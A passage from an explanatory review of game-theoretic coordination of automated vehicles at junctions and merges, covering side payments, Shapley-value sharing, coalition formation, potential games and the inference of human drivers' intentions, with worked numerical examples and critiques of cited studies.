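If they agree on the new plan, their joint payoff is (G − L)/2. Lin and Jabari split it in half as a "natural compromise", so each group should end up with (G − L)/4. The payees start from −L/2 under the new plan. The payment that brings them up to their share is:

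(G − L)/4 + L/2 = (G + L)/4

The payers split this bill in proportion to the value of the time each saves, and the payees split the receipts in proportion to the value of the time each loses.

This payment can leave the payees worse off than under the old plan. If the new plan gains the payers 8 cents and loses the payees 4, the payment is 3 cents, which leaves the payers 5 cents ahead and the payees 1 cent behind. Both groups are still 1 cent better off than with the coin toss, which would have given the payers an average gain of 4 cents and the payees an average loss of 2. The payees break even against the old plan only when the payers' gain is three times the payees' loss. The payers always come out ahead if the new plan is worth adopting.

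If the old plan were the disagreement point, the groups would split the full gain of 4 cents equally. The payment would rise to 6 cents, and each group would be 2 cents better off than under the old plan. Lin and Jabari's method therefore satisfies individual rationality relative to the coin toss, but not always relative to a vehicle's existing place.

In the example with the bus, C gains 32 cents and the two cars lose 10 between them, so C would pay 10.5. A would receive 6.3 cents and B 4.2, which leaves them 0.3 and 0.2 cents better off than if the vehicles went in order of arrival. The payments just cover the cars' losses because C gains slightly more than three times what they lose.

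Lin and Jabari could defend the coin toss by pointing out that the old plan is not always the order of arrival. Under one of their control methods, the old plan is the best order the controller had found before the latest vehicle arrived, so a vehicle may have its place because of earlier trades. But a driver who has already paid for a place is likely to see it as their own, and would have to give it up for less than it is worth.

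### What the simulations found

Lin and Jabari simulated a junction of four three-lane roads, with at least 54,000 vehicle arrivals in each scenario. They drew values of time from a skewed distribution with a mean of €14.10 an hour and a standard deviation of €9. At the mean, ten seconds are worth about 4 cents, so the vehicles' software would have to handle the payments.

They measure a vehicle's benefit as the value of the time it saves compared with first come, first served, minus what it pays. When every vehicle took part, most benefited on average, and the benefit rose with the value of time and with traffic. Vehicles that benefited on average may still have lost in individual trades of the kind described above.

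The study also tested a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid to an operator. In light traffic, the auction's average benefit was always negative. In heavy traffic, it beat first come, first served, which doesn't account for the value of each vehicle's time. Direct payments between vehicles had a higher average benefit at every level of traffic.

Part of this advantage comes from how it is measured. Payments between vehicles cancel out across the group, while money paid to an operator counts as a loss. The auction would look better if the operator returned the revenue to drivers or spent it on their roads. A fairer test would count the operator's revenue as a benefit to someone.

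Lin and Jabari also measured each vehicle's loss, the value of its delay plus any payment it made. Their method produced a lower average loss than either first come, first served or a controller that minimised total delay. Neither alternative takes values of time into account, so most of the improvement presumably comes from letting vehicles with high values go first. The payments may persuade owners to report those values honestly and to accept the result.

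A further simulation had four junctions along a main road. Payments combined with coordinated signals gave the lowest average loss. Payments without coordination did almost as well, and coordinated signals without payments did far worse.

The average loss rose significantly as fewer vehicles took part, and slightly when the controller could communicate only with vehicles closer to the junction. With fewer values of time available, the controller can arrange fewer useful trades. Because it values non-participants' time at zero, it can also delay them without counting the delay as a loss or paying them for it.

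### Lying about the value of time

A payment based on reported values gives vehicles a reason to misreport them. Suppose the bus in the three-vehicle example reports a cost of 5 cents per second instead of 8. Its ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, but it still goes first. Under equal splitting, it pays 16 cents instead of 22, and A and B bear the loss.

Lin and Jabari tested misreporting in traffic of 1,200 vehicles an hour by letting one vehicle lie while the others told the truth. Reporting a value that was too high or too low tended to reduce the lying vehicle's benefit. When they removed the payments but still gave priority to vehicles that reported high values, vehicles always had a reason to exaggerate.

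The payment formula helps explain the result. A vehicle that overstates its value gets priority more often but pays more for it. If it understates its value, it pays less but may give up its place for too little compensation. The vehicle does not know in advance what others will report or whether it will pay or be paid, so it cannot easily choose a profitable lie.

A vehicle with better information could profit by lying. For example, if one payer would gain 8 cents from a new plan and one payee would lose 4, the payment is 3 cents when both report truthfully. If the payer knows the payee's loss and reports a gain of only 5 cents, the controller still adopts the plan, but the payment falls to 2.25 cents. If the payee instead reports a loss of 7 cents, the payment rises to 3.75 cents. The simulation suggests that a vehicle lying alone does badly when it knows little about the others. It did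 not test fleets that pool their information or many vehicles that lie at once.

Better protection for vehicles' existing places would also give payees more reason to exaggerate their losses. If the disagreement point is the old plan instead of Lin and Jabari's coin toss, the payment rises from (G + L)/4 to (G + L)/2. Each cent of exaggeration then adds half a cent to the payment instead of a quarter of a cent, as long as the new plan still goes ahead.

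A rule is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is everyone's best choice whatever others do. *Characterizations of Pareto-efficient, fair, and strategy-proof allocation rules in queueing problems* identifies the only queueing rule that is strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient and meets a weak requirement to treat equals equally. As in Maniquet's model, nobody starts with a place in the queue, so the result does not show how to buy a place from a vehicle that can refuse to sell.

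Lin and Jabari also considered a vehicle that deliberately stops at the junction to collect payments for letting others go. In their simulation, the vehicle blocked one of two lanes, its value of time ranged from $1 to $40 an hour, and traffic ranged from 100 to 900 vehicles an hour in each lane. In every case, the vehicle's net income from payments was less than the value of the time it lost. Other vehicles queued behind it, so its side of the junction won priority more often, and it then had to pay as well. The result depends on the vehicle being at risk of having to make payments whenever it can collect them.

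### Auctions, credits and envy

Lin and Jabari review several other ways of pricing priority. Schepperle and Böhm used second-price auctions and found a lower average cost of travel time than under first come, first served. But Vasirani and Ossowski found that, in heavy traffic, favouring vehicles with a high value of time significantly increased the average delay. Levin and Boyles found a similar problem with first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid. Letting one vehicle with an urgent trip go ahead may delay many less urgent ones. Gende reduced the delay by holding auctions only on the busiest approaches.

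Credits can replace money, with the operator handing them out free at regular intervals and vehicles spending them on priority. Carlino and colleagues designed a second-price auction with credits in which a vehicle could bid zero. Credit schemes take no money from drivers as a group, but Lin and Jabari consider them impractical because they take time and complicate travel. Drivers would have to decide, for example, whether to spend their credits today or save them for a more urgent trip.

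Schepperle and colleagues proposed another rule for direct payments, in which a vehicle receives exactly the value of the time it loses. This satisfies individual rationality if the vehicle reports its value truthfully, but the driver gets no share of the gain and so has little reason to take part.

Lloret-Batlle and Jayakrishnan instead chose payments that reduce envy. A driver envies another if, at the given prices, the driver would rather have the other's place and payment. According to Lin and Jabari, Lloret-Batlle and Jayakrishnan tried to minimise envy because eliminating it is difficult in practice.

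In the three-vehicle example, a rule that seems fair on other grounds can cause envy. Under the Shapley value based on the order of arrival, B goes second and receives 13 cents, while A goes last and receives 11. Both cars need two seconds to cross, so A's driver would prefer B's place and payment. Under equal splitting, A receives 13 cents and B receives 9, and A's driver would rather keep A's own place and payment. B's Shapley share is larger because its position lets it block a trade, but A's driver may not accept that as a reason for being paid less to wait longer.

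### Rich and poor drivers

Drivers with more money can usually pay more to save time. A ten-second delay costs about 11 cents for a driver who values time at €40 an hour, but about 2 cents for one who values it at €8. A controller that minimises the total cost in money will therefore tend to send the richer driver first, even if the poorer one is late for work and the richer one is going to the shops.

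Lin and Jabari argue that auctions can widen the gap between rich and poor, because better-off drivers tend to place a higher value on their time. With direct payments, the money at least goes to those who wait instead of to an operator. Poorer drivers would still wait more often, and under the coin-toss rule the payment may not cover their loss. Equal credits weaken the link between income and priority, unless drivers can buy and sell them for money.

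People also care about how they lose their place in a queue. *Paid Priority in Service Systems Theory and Experiments* notes that paid priority lowers the total cost of waiting by serving customers with high waiting costs first, but provokes objections about fairness, income inequality and the right to a place in the queue. It quotes people who complained when Disney began charging for a queue-skipping service that had once been free.

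The experiments in *Trading places* let customers in a queue trade places with each other, because letting people pay to move ahead may help those who can afford it and harm the others. Participants who voted between two auctions tended to favour the one that the server initiates. A junction controller that proposes trades would have a similar role to the server, but people in an experimental queue do not face the dangers of a junction or have to decide within seconds.

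### Sharing rewards in machine learning

Some researchers use the Shapley value to train the software that drives the vehicles. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that most such methods assume the vehicles will cooperate during training, but a self-interested vehicle might prefer to maximise its own speed.

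Han and colleagues define a coalition's value as its total expected reward from the current situation onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The Shapley value then divides the whole reward among the vehicles according to what each contributes by sharing information and cooperating. They prove that this division lies in the core if the game is convex. The game may not be convex if adding a vehicle causes congestion. In their experiments, dividing the reward this way improved the group's total reward, as well as speed and comfort.

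The method's rewards exist only inside the training program. They can teach the software to give way, but an owner whose vehicle waits longer as a result receives no money.

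## The case for letting each vehicle choose its coalition

A vehicle that is delayed by its coalition's plan can be paid to stay or allowed to leave. Researchers who favour letting it leave treat full cooperation as a possible outcome rather than an assumption. They write rules for how vehicles join and leave coalitions as the traffic around them changes.

Peng Hang, Chen Lv and three co-authors at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore argued for letting each vehicle choose its coalition in *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone* (2021). They point out that passengers want different things. A family with a baby prefers a smooth, safe ride, while a rush-hour commuter wants to arrive early. A central controller that optimizes only for traffic efficiency ignores these preferences, so some owners will not want to hand over control.

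### Costs and driving styles

Their example is a motorway with two main lanes and an on-ramp. V1, on the ramp, has to move into the near lane, where V2 is driving almost level with it. V2 can slow down, speed up or move into the far lane, where it would affect V3. Only these three CAVs are players in the game, not the vehicles ahead of or behind them.

Each player's cost has three parts:

J = w₁ × safety + w₂ × comfort + w₃ × efficiency

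The safety cost rises as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks and, if the player is closing in, with the square of the speed difference. If the player changes lanes, the calculation uses its neighbour in the new lane instead. The safety cost also rises when the player drifts from the centre of the lane or passes close to others during a lane change. The comfort cost is based on squared jerk, both forwards and sideways. The efficiency cost is based on the squared difference between the player's speed and its target, which is the speed limit or the speed of the vehicle ahead, whichever is lower.

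The weights define three driving styles:

| Weight on | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Comfort | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Efficiency | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An aggressive CAV still drives more gently than many humans. Whatever its style, it cannot accelerate or brake at more than 4 metres per second squared, and its jerk, speed and steering are also limited.

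### Joining and leaving

The players can group themselves in four main ways:

- Each vehicle acts alone.
- V1 and V2 cooperate, and V3 acts alone.
- All three form the grand coalition.
- All three cooperate, and a fourth vehicle close behind V1 copies V1's moves after a short delay.

Separate coalitions S₁ to Sₘ may merge into a larger coalition H if this does not raise their total cost:

J(H) ≤ J(S₁) + … + J(Sₘ)

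Otherwise H splits up. The coalition must also be individually rational, meaning that no member's cost is higher than it would be alone. The Shapley value sets each member's share of the joint cost.

The algorithm runs in this order:

1. When V1 enters the merging zone, the software identifies its neighbours in the two main lanes.
2. In each lane, it groups vehicles that follow one another closely and have the same driving style. Each group then counts as one player.
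3. It places the groups from all three lanes in a grand coalition.
4. It compares each group's share of the joint cost with its cost alone, and removes any group whose share is higher.
5. If one group leaves, the other two stay together. If two or three leave, every group acts alone.
6. It calculates the best movements for each coalition and sends them to the vehicles.

At each time step, the software predicts the vehicles' motion five steps ahead. In simulations with three vehicles, each step took about 0.06 seconds to compute.

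The algorithm can miss useful coalitions because it only checks which groups would leave the largest one. It does not check whether two groups that leave would gain by cooperating with each other, or whether the two that remain after one leaves still benefit from staying together.

### Why the aggressive vehicle leaves

The researchers simulated the merge with the three vehicles acting alone and then together in the grand coalition. The vehicles started almost side by side at 18 to 20 metres per second, behind traffic moving at 26. All three were moderate in one scenario, and V1 was aggressive in the other. The costs have no physical unit.

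| | All moderate, alone | All moderate, together | V1 aggressive, alone | V1 aggressive, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 62,598 | 62,196 | 71,527 | 72,903 |
| V2 | 55,560 | 55,086 | 68,933 | 67,071 |
| V3 | 48,521 | 47,983 | 65,914 | 64,297 |
| Total | 166,679 | 165,265 | 206,374 | 204,271 |

When three moderate vehicles cooperate, each has a lower cost than it would alone, though their total cost falls by only 1,414, less than 1%. When V1 is aggressive, cooperation lowers the total by 2,103, but V1's own cost rises by 1,376 because it drives more slowly in the grand coalition than it would alone, and its cost depends mostly on speed. The researchers conclude that V1 would not join.

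But V2 and V3 gain 3,479 between them, enough to repay V1's loss in full and still have 2,103 left. If the three shared the remainder equally, each would end up 701 better off than alone, and V1's cost would fall to 70,826. V1 has a reason to leave only because V2 and V3 keep everything they gain.

The paper's own rules support the same conclusion. The merging rule keeps the grand coalition together because 204,271 is less than 206,374. The individual rationality condition uses Shapley shares, but the paper applies it to V1's cost before dividing the saving.

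They do not report what any pair of vehicles could achieve, so nobody can calculate the Shapley value or the core from their results. It is still possible to work out what would drive V1 away under Shapley shares. Let s₁₂, s₁₃ and s₂₃ be the amounts each pair would save by cooperating. V1's share of the 2,103 is then:

(s₁₂ + s₁₃)/6 + (2,103 − s₂₃)/3

If neither pair containing V1 would make a loss, this is negative only when s₂₃ is greater than 2,103. V1 would therefore leave only if V2 and V3 could save more without it than all three save together, in which case the grand coalition would not be the best grouping anyway.

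V1's cost after leaving is also uncertain. The 71,527 figure applies when all three vehicles act alone, but if only V1 leaves, the algorithm keeps V2 and V3 together, and they might give V1 more or less room. A characteristic function cannot capture this dependence on outsiders.

The costs are also hard to add together. V1's cost consists mainly of lost speed, while the moderate vehicles give more weight to safety and comfort, so a unit of V1's cost may not be worth a unit of theirs. V2 and V3 would still gain enough to compensate V1 as long as one unit of V1's cost is worth less than about 2.5 units of theirs. Side payments would require someone to set that exchange rate.

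V2 and V3 stay moderate in both scenarios, so their costs are easier to compare. When all three vehicles act alone, changing V1 from moderate to aggressive raises V2's cost by 24% and V3's by 36%, a combined increase of 30,766. Cooperation then reduces their combined cost by only 3,479. In this one simulated merge, V1's driving style affected its neighbours far more than its decision to join did.

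### Five vehicles

A second test added V4 behind V1 on the ramp and V5 behind V3 in the far lane. When all five vehicles were moderate, they all joined the grand coalition. V2 slowed down and moved into the far lane to let V1 and V4 in.

When V3 and V5 were aggressive, they left as a pair, and V3 did not give way to V2. V2 had to stay in its lane and slow down, while V1 and V4 sped up to keep a safe distance.

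Caution could also break up the coalition. With a conservative V2 and four moderate vehicles, the coalition split into three groups: V1 with V4, V2 alone, and V3 with V5. V2 slowed down early instead of changing lanes. Under the algorithm's rules, a three-way split requires at least two of the groups to prefer leaving, so V2 cannot have been the only vehicle that preferred to leave.

The paper reports the coalitions, paths and speeds in these scenarios but not the costs, so it is unclear whether the remaining vehicles could have kept V3 and V5 in the coalition at an acceptable cost to themselves.

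### Belonging to a coalition in part

Four of the five researchers later replaced the choice between joining and leaving with degrees of membership. *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (Hang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses fuzzy coalitions, in which a player can divide its participation among several coalitions. At a junction without signals, each CAV belongs to the grand coalition to a degree p, between 0 and 1, and to a coalition containing only itself to 1 − p.

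The degree depends on the vehicle's aggressiveness κ, which runs from −1 (very conservative) to 1 (very aggressive). With the parameters that Hang and colleagues chose, their bell-shaped formula comes to:

p = e^(−πκ²)

A vehicle with κ = 0 participates fully. Participation falls to 0.46 at κ = 0.5, to 0.13 at 0.8 and to 0.04 at 1. The curve is symmetric, so a very cautious vehicle cooperates as little as a very aggressive one. This is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about drivers.

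Aggressiveness also determines how a vehicle weighs safety against efficiency. The weight on efficiency is 1/(1 + e^(−2κ)), which is 0.5 at κ = 0 and 0.83 at κ = 0.8. The safety cost rises when two vehicles would reach a conflict point at nearly the same time and when a vehicle is closing in on the one ahead. The efficiency cost is the squared time gap to the vehicle ahead.

The software then solves a two-level problem. The upper level minimises the sum of all the vehicles' costs, each multiplied by that vehicle's p, and the lower level minimises each vehicle's own cost. If every p is 0, this becomes a non-cooperative game, and if every p is 1, it becomes ordinary joint optimisation. The software allocates the benefit using a fuzzy version of the Shapley value, then checks individual rationality. If the solution fails this check for a vehicle, the software sets that vehicle's participation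 to zero and solves the problem again.

A four-vehicle test compared the method against no cooperation and full cooperation. The table gives root-mean-square speeds, a type of average, in metres per second. The participation figures follow from the formula and apply only to the fuzzy coalition.

| Vehicle | κ | Participation | No cooperation | Fuzzy coalition | Grand coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
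| V1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 6.29 | 6.14 | 6.07 |
| V2 | −0.1 | 0.97 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| V3 | −0.2 | 0.88 | 4.01 | 4.29 | 4.85 |
| V4 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.31 | 5.35 | 5.74 |
| All | | | 4.83 | 4.96 | 5.23 |

Hang and colleagues call the fuzzy coalition a good trade-off between individual and social benefits, but their results are less favorable. Compared with no cooperation, V1 loses about two thirds as much speed in the fuzzy coalition as in the grand coalition, but the group gets only a third of the gain. The grand coalition was also safer by one measure, although some vehicles passed closer to each other. The shortest time to collision between V1 and any other vehicle was 2.01 seconds in the grand coalition, against 1.70 in the fuzzy coalition and 1.52 without cooperation.

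In a larger test with eight vehicles and ten conflicts, the fuzzy coalition raised the overall speed to 5.77 metres per second, from 4.60 with an earlier method that resolved conflicts without a central controller. Every vehicle went faster. The shortest time to collision improved in six conflicts and worsened in four. The two methods differ in many ways, so partial membership may not explain the improvement.

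### Who sets the driving style

In both papers, the researchers assigned a style to each vehicle they tested. All the vehicles were CAVs, and both teams leave human drivers to future work. An "aggressive" vehicle in these simulations still reports its position truthfully, observes the safety limits and follows the plan the software gives it. It differs from the others only in its weights and, in the fuzzy version, its degree of participation.

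If owners could choose the driving style themselves, many might choose an aggressive one. Hang and colleagues ran a three-vehicle test in which V2 and V3 had κ = 0. V1's speed was 4.96 metres per second when it was conservative (κ = −0.8), 5.71 at κ = 0 and 6.26 when it was fully aggressive (κ = 1). Raising V1's κ from 0 to 1 barely slowed V2 and V3, but it cut the shortest time to collision from 2.01 to 1.60 seconds, close to the permitted minimum of 1.5.

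When all three vehicles were highly aggressive, the overall speed was 6.37 metres per second, compared with 4.42 when all were conservative. The higher speed probably came mostly from the greater weight the aggressive vehicles gave to efficiency, because they were barely cooperating. By Hang and colleagues' own formula, their participation levels were only 0.04, 0.13 and 0.04. Hang and colleagues instead credit collaborative decision-making with keeping aggressive driving from slowing the traffic, and say that human drivers could not achieve this.

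### Newer rules for forming coalitions

Some later methods let vehicles compensate one another, which could have kept the aggressive V1 in its coalition. Heshami and Kattan (2024), in *Towards Self-Organizing connected and autonomous Vehicles*, model up to nine CAVs that choose lanes on a three-lane motorway. The vehicles keep comparing possible coalitions, and those that cooperate can earn tradable credits. In simulation, this approach improved traffic compared with non-cooperative decisions. But the number of possible groupings grows quickly. Three vehicles can divide into coalitions in five ways, five vehicles in 52 and nine in 21,147.

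The missing pair values are less of a problem in truck platooning, where trucks save energy by driving close behind one another. *Stable and Fair Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Platooning* (2025) gives a direct formula for each truck's Shapley value in a fleet of electric and fuel-powered trucks. *Optimal Platoon Formation and Stable Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Fleets* (2025) adds a limit on platoon length. It identifies the grouping with the greatest total benefit and a way to share that benefit that keeps the grouping stable. Such a formula is harder to find for a merge, because the value of a coalition there depends on the positions and speeds of all the vehicles nearby.

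*Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies the Shapley test that the 2021 merging study specified but did not carry out, in a general theory that does not deal with vehicles. A player leaves its coalition if its Shapley value is negative, meaning that on average it makes the coalition worse off. If the remaining members still include someone with a negative value, the whole coalition dissolves. Coalitions then merge in pairs whenever this increases their total value. Zhu and Han prove that, if no player has a negative value alone, the process either settles or enters a cycle in which neither total value nor fairness changes. A fast driver would not leave a coalition just because it loses time there. The theory leaves out the effect of players outside a coalition, which can be large when traffic merges.

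A method can be called a coalition game without giving vehicles a choice. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Emergency Scenarios*, study a multi-lane platoon of CAVs that has to break up to avoid a hazard and then re-form. The leading vehicle decides how to divide the platoon, using a program trained by trial and error, and a coalition game then selects each member's manoeuvre. Human-driven vehicles appear only as background traffic. This method may suit a platoon whose members have already agreed to travel together, but it does not help determine whether a vehicle from outside the platoon would join.

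Free choice also disadvantages vehicles that a coalition excludes. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) warns that CAVs choosing routes may form exclusive clubs. A rule based only on members' gains would permit such clubs at a merge.

Other researchers have begun to include human drivers. Zhan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Game-theoretic decision-making and motion control for connected and automated vehicles*, combine cooperative and non-cooperative games at multi-lane merges. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses the Shapley value to identify the group's most influential vehicles, rather than to divide the gain, and gives their behaviour priority when optimising the plan.

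Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, give human drivers partial membership. In their on-ramp model, a coalition's value is:

v = Σ uᵢ + Σ pⱼuⱼ

The first sum covers the automated vehicles' payoffs. The second covers the human drivers' payoffs, each multiplied by pⱼ, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how much that driver trusts automated vehicles. Two automated vehicles in conflict play a cooperative game, while an automated vehicle and a human driver play a non-cooperative one.

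Pan and colleagues tested the model with 36 people in a driving simulator, half of them aggressive drivers and half defensive. Each could decide whether to let an automated vehicle merge. The automated vehicle slowed down markedly when an aggressive driver had little trust in it. Average speeds were 13 to 15 metres per second with the model and 11 to 13 with a version that ignored trust, and the model also gave a smoother ride. The minimum time gap did not differ significantly, and there were no collisions.

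The software estimates trust indirectly. It predicts many possible paths for the human-driven vehicle, labels each one as moving ahead, falling back or uncertain, and sets pⱼ to the proportion that are not uncertain. A driver who clearly accelerates to close the gap therefore scores as highly as one who clearly slows down to open it. So pⱼ measures how predictable drivers are, which helps an automated vehicle plan around them but does not show that they are willing to cooperate.

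## The case for not assuming cooperation

Some researchers think a coordinator should infer what each human driver wants, predict what that driver will do, and plan the automated vehicles' movements around the prediction. On their view, it should neither assume that drivers will follow its passing order nor pay them to do so, because the predictions are all it needs. Software can sometimes make these predictions even when a driver does not want to cooperate.

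The case for not assuming cooperation is that a coordinator can instruct a CAV to wait but can only predict whether a human driver will, and a wrong prediction can cause a crash. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which people, in turn, expected automated vehicles to be aware of their intentions, act as they expected, and behave in ways they could understand.

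*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, by Shiyu Fang, Peng Hang and five colleagues, presents one detailed version of this approach, an adaptive potential game. The game does not assume that human drivers will follow the passing order, but it still relies on drivers to share true information, because it assumes that the system receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 80 metres of the junction.

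### From individual goals to a system goal

The method gives each vehicle i a utility, a number that measures how well an outcome suits it:

uᵢ = sᵢ(aᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the vehicle's action. The self term s depends only on that action and is higher when the vehicle is close to its destination and moving smoothly. The pair term g depends on the actions of two vehicles and equals the difference between their expected arrival times at their conflict point. If one vehicle is two seconds away and the other five, the pair term is 3 for both. The software adds up these terms over a short planning period, giving less weight to later moments.

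The designers build a system function from the same parts:

P = Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The second sum counts each pair once. When vehicle 1 changes its action, the only terms of P that change are its self term and the pair terms that include it. Those are exactly the terms in its utility, so P and u₁ change by the same amount. A game with such a function is an exact potential game, and the function is its potential. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022) proved in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* that driving costs of this form have a potential. In their simulations, planning with potential games worked better than reinforcement learning when surrounding vehicles ignored safety.

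The potential function P lets software treat a contest between self-interested vehicles as a single optimisation problem. When P is at its maximum, no vehicle can raise its own utility by changing only its own action, because that would also raise P. The plan that maximises P is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the designers do not have to label any vehicle as cooperative or selfish in advance.

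The group's total utility counts every pair term twice, once for each vehicle, while the potential counts it only once. In an invented example, squeezing through a small gap is worth 3 to one driver but exposes both drivers to a risk that each values at −2. The potential rises by 1 because it includes only that driver's risk, but total utility falls by 1 because it includes the other driver's too. The plan with the highest potential can therefore be worse for the group than another plan.

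### A two-vehicle example

Suppose a human drives vehicle 1, and vehicle 2 is a CAV. If only vehicle 1 goes, it gains 2. If only vehicle 2 goes, it gains 3. In either case, the vehicle that yields gains nothing. If both go, they crash and each loses 10. If both yield, they waste time and each loses 1.

| Outcome | Vehicle 1's utility | Vehicle 2's utility | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2 goes, vehicle 1 yields | 0 | 3 | 3 |
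| Vehicle 1 goes, vehicle 2 yields | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both yield | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both go | −8 | −7 | −5 |

The coordinator plans for vehicle 2 to go first because that order has the highest potential. But both passing orders are equilibria. Vehicle 1's driver would rather go first, and may expect the CAV to stop. If the driver goes first while the CAV follows the plan, the two vehicles crash.

Game theorists call this kind of game chicken. It has a third equilibrium, in which each vehicle chooses at random, going with a set probability. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that uses such an equilibrium to settle the crossing order. In the example, vehicle 1 would go with probability 4/11 and vehicle 2 with probability 3/11, so they would crash in about one encounter in ten. If the penalty for a crash were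 1,000 for each vehicle instead of 10, they would crash in about one encounter in 83,500.

The adaptive method instead tries to identify which equilibrium the human is heading for. Suppose the software detects that vehicle 1 is still moving and raises its estimate of what going first is worth to the driver from 2 to 4. The potential is now 4 if vehicle 1 goes first and still 3 if vehicle 2 does, so the planned order reverses and the CAV yields. The estimate can be inaccurate as long as it is above 3, which is what going first is worth to vehicle 2. A driver who learned this might push ahead on purpose to make the CAV yield.

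### Estimating what a driver wants

To represent different drivers, the designers add two weights to each vehicle's utility:

uᵢ = αᵢsᵢ + βᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

A driver with a high α cares mostly about getting ahead, while one with a high β is sensitive to conflict and drives cautiously. In the example, raising α₁ from 1 to 2 makes going worth 4 instead of 2.

The software repeats four steps:

1. It finds the joint plan with the highest system function, which includes a predicted action for each human driver.
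2. The CAVs carry out their part of the plan, and the software observes what the human drivers actually do.
3. It updates α and β for each human driver.
4. It recalculates every vehicle's Shapley value, which serves as a further weight in the next plan.

The update in the third step amounts to:

new α = old α + μ × (observed self term − predicted self term)

The learning rate μ sets how fast the estimate changes. The rule for β is the same, with pair terms in place of self terms. If a driver makes more progress than predicted, α rises, and if the driver leaves a smaller gap than predicted, β falls. In the example, the software predicted that vehicle 1 would yield, which gives a self term of 0, but it went, which gives a self term of 2. With μ at 0.5, α₁ rises from 1 to 2. In one of the designers' simulations, this kind of update showed that a human-driven vehicle was not going to slow down,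 and two CAVs then slowed down.

The published formula is harder to interpret. It subtracts the derivative, with respect to α, of the difference between the predicted and observed rewards. This gives the rule above only if the rewards already include the factor α. Otherwise the driver's actual behaviour has no effect on the formula, because that behaviour does not depend on the software's estimate. The rule also has no lower limit, so a weight could become negative. A negative β would describe a driver who seeks out conflict.

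A more basic difficulty is that behaviour depends on what drivers believe as well as what they want. In the example, a driver for whom going is worth 2 should go if they think the chance of the CAV going is below 27%. If going is worth 4, the limit is 45%. A driver who pulls out may therefore be in no particular hurry but confident that the CAV will stop. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) addresses this by estimating what each agent thinks the others want.

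Slow reactions can also look like aggression. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted a model to the paths of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Among those with another vehicle nearby, the median delay in perceiving it was 1.31 seconds. During that delay, a driver who is going to yield may move just like one who is not.

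The same study suggests that ordinary traffic reveals little about β. Khakpour and colleagues gave each driver a weight for avoiding conflict, similar to β. For 71% of the 55 drivers, adjusting this weight did not appreciably change how well the model matched the recorded path, because crossing vehicles rarely came close to each other. But when the researchers simulated vehicles arriving within two seconds of each other, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. A coordinator may therefore learn how a driver handles conflict only when a conflict is already close.

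An automated vehicle can find out sooner how drivers will respond by testing them. In the simulations of *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vehicle on a ramp accelerated to see how drivers on the main road responded, then merged in front of a more conservative one. When all the drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could merge. The test creates a small conflict to avoid a larger one, and it needs road that a short ramp may not have.

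Software can also allow for the fact that people do not always choose their best option. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, estimate payoffs from go-or-yield choices by assuming that better options are only more likely. In one of their two models, the probability that a driver goes is:

e^(λ × utility of going) / [ e^(λ × utility of going) + e^(λ × utility of yielding) ]

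A driver with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high λ almost always takes the better option. Suppose λ is 0.2, the CAV is going, and the software assigns equal probability to going being worth 2 or 4 to the human. The driver would go 17% of the time if the value is 2 and 23% if it is 4. Seeing the driver go therefore raises the probability of the higher value only from 50% to 58%. The CAV still has to brake at once, but the driver's choice is only weak evidence of aggression. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested their models on artificial games and simulated traffic, so it is still unclear how well the formula describes real drivers.

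### Local and global optima

*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* claims that its method leads to the best possible plan for the system. The proof uses an improvement path, in which the vehicles take turns making changes that raise their own utility. Each change also raises the potential, and the number of possible actions is finite, so the path must end. The proof then treats the endpoint as the global maximum, but shows only that the potential is higher there than at earlier points on the path.

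The two-vehicle example shows why this does not follow. Both vehicles start by yielding, at a potential of −1, and vehicle 1 moves first. It gains 3 by going, which raises the potential to 2. Vehicle 2 would now lose 7 by going, and vehicle 1 would lose 3 by yielding again, so the path ends there, below the maximum of 3. The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) correctly state that every maximum of the potential is an equilibrium, and that every improvement path that cannot continue ends at an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

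The paper also argues that the global optimum is unique, which would prevent deadlock and collisions by leaving no doubt about who goes first. But if going is worth 3 to both vehicles, the two orders have the same potential, so neither is a unique optimum. Even a unique optimum would not stop a human driver from following the other equilibrium.

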